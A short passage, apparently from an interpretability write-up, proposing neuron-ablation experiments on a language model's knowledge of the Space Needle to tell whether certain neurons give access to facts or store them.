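Researchers could distinguish access from storage by trying to erase facts instead of overwriting them. In one model, they could ablate the Space Needle's entity neuron and ask about its city, height and age in several phrasings. If the neuron provides access, all three facts should become harder to recall, and supplying the missing signal at a later layer should restore them. They could then ablate the neurons that seem to store only the city, along with any backups. If a few neurons store that fact, the model should lose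 the city in every phrasing but keep the height and age. If storage is distributed, recall should decline gradually as they remove more neurons, with no small set responsible for most of the loss.
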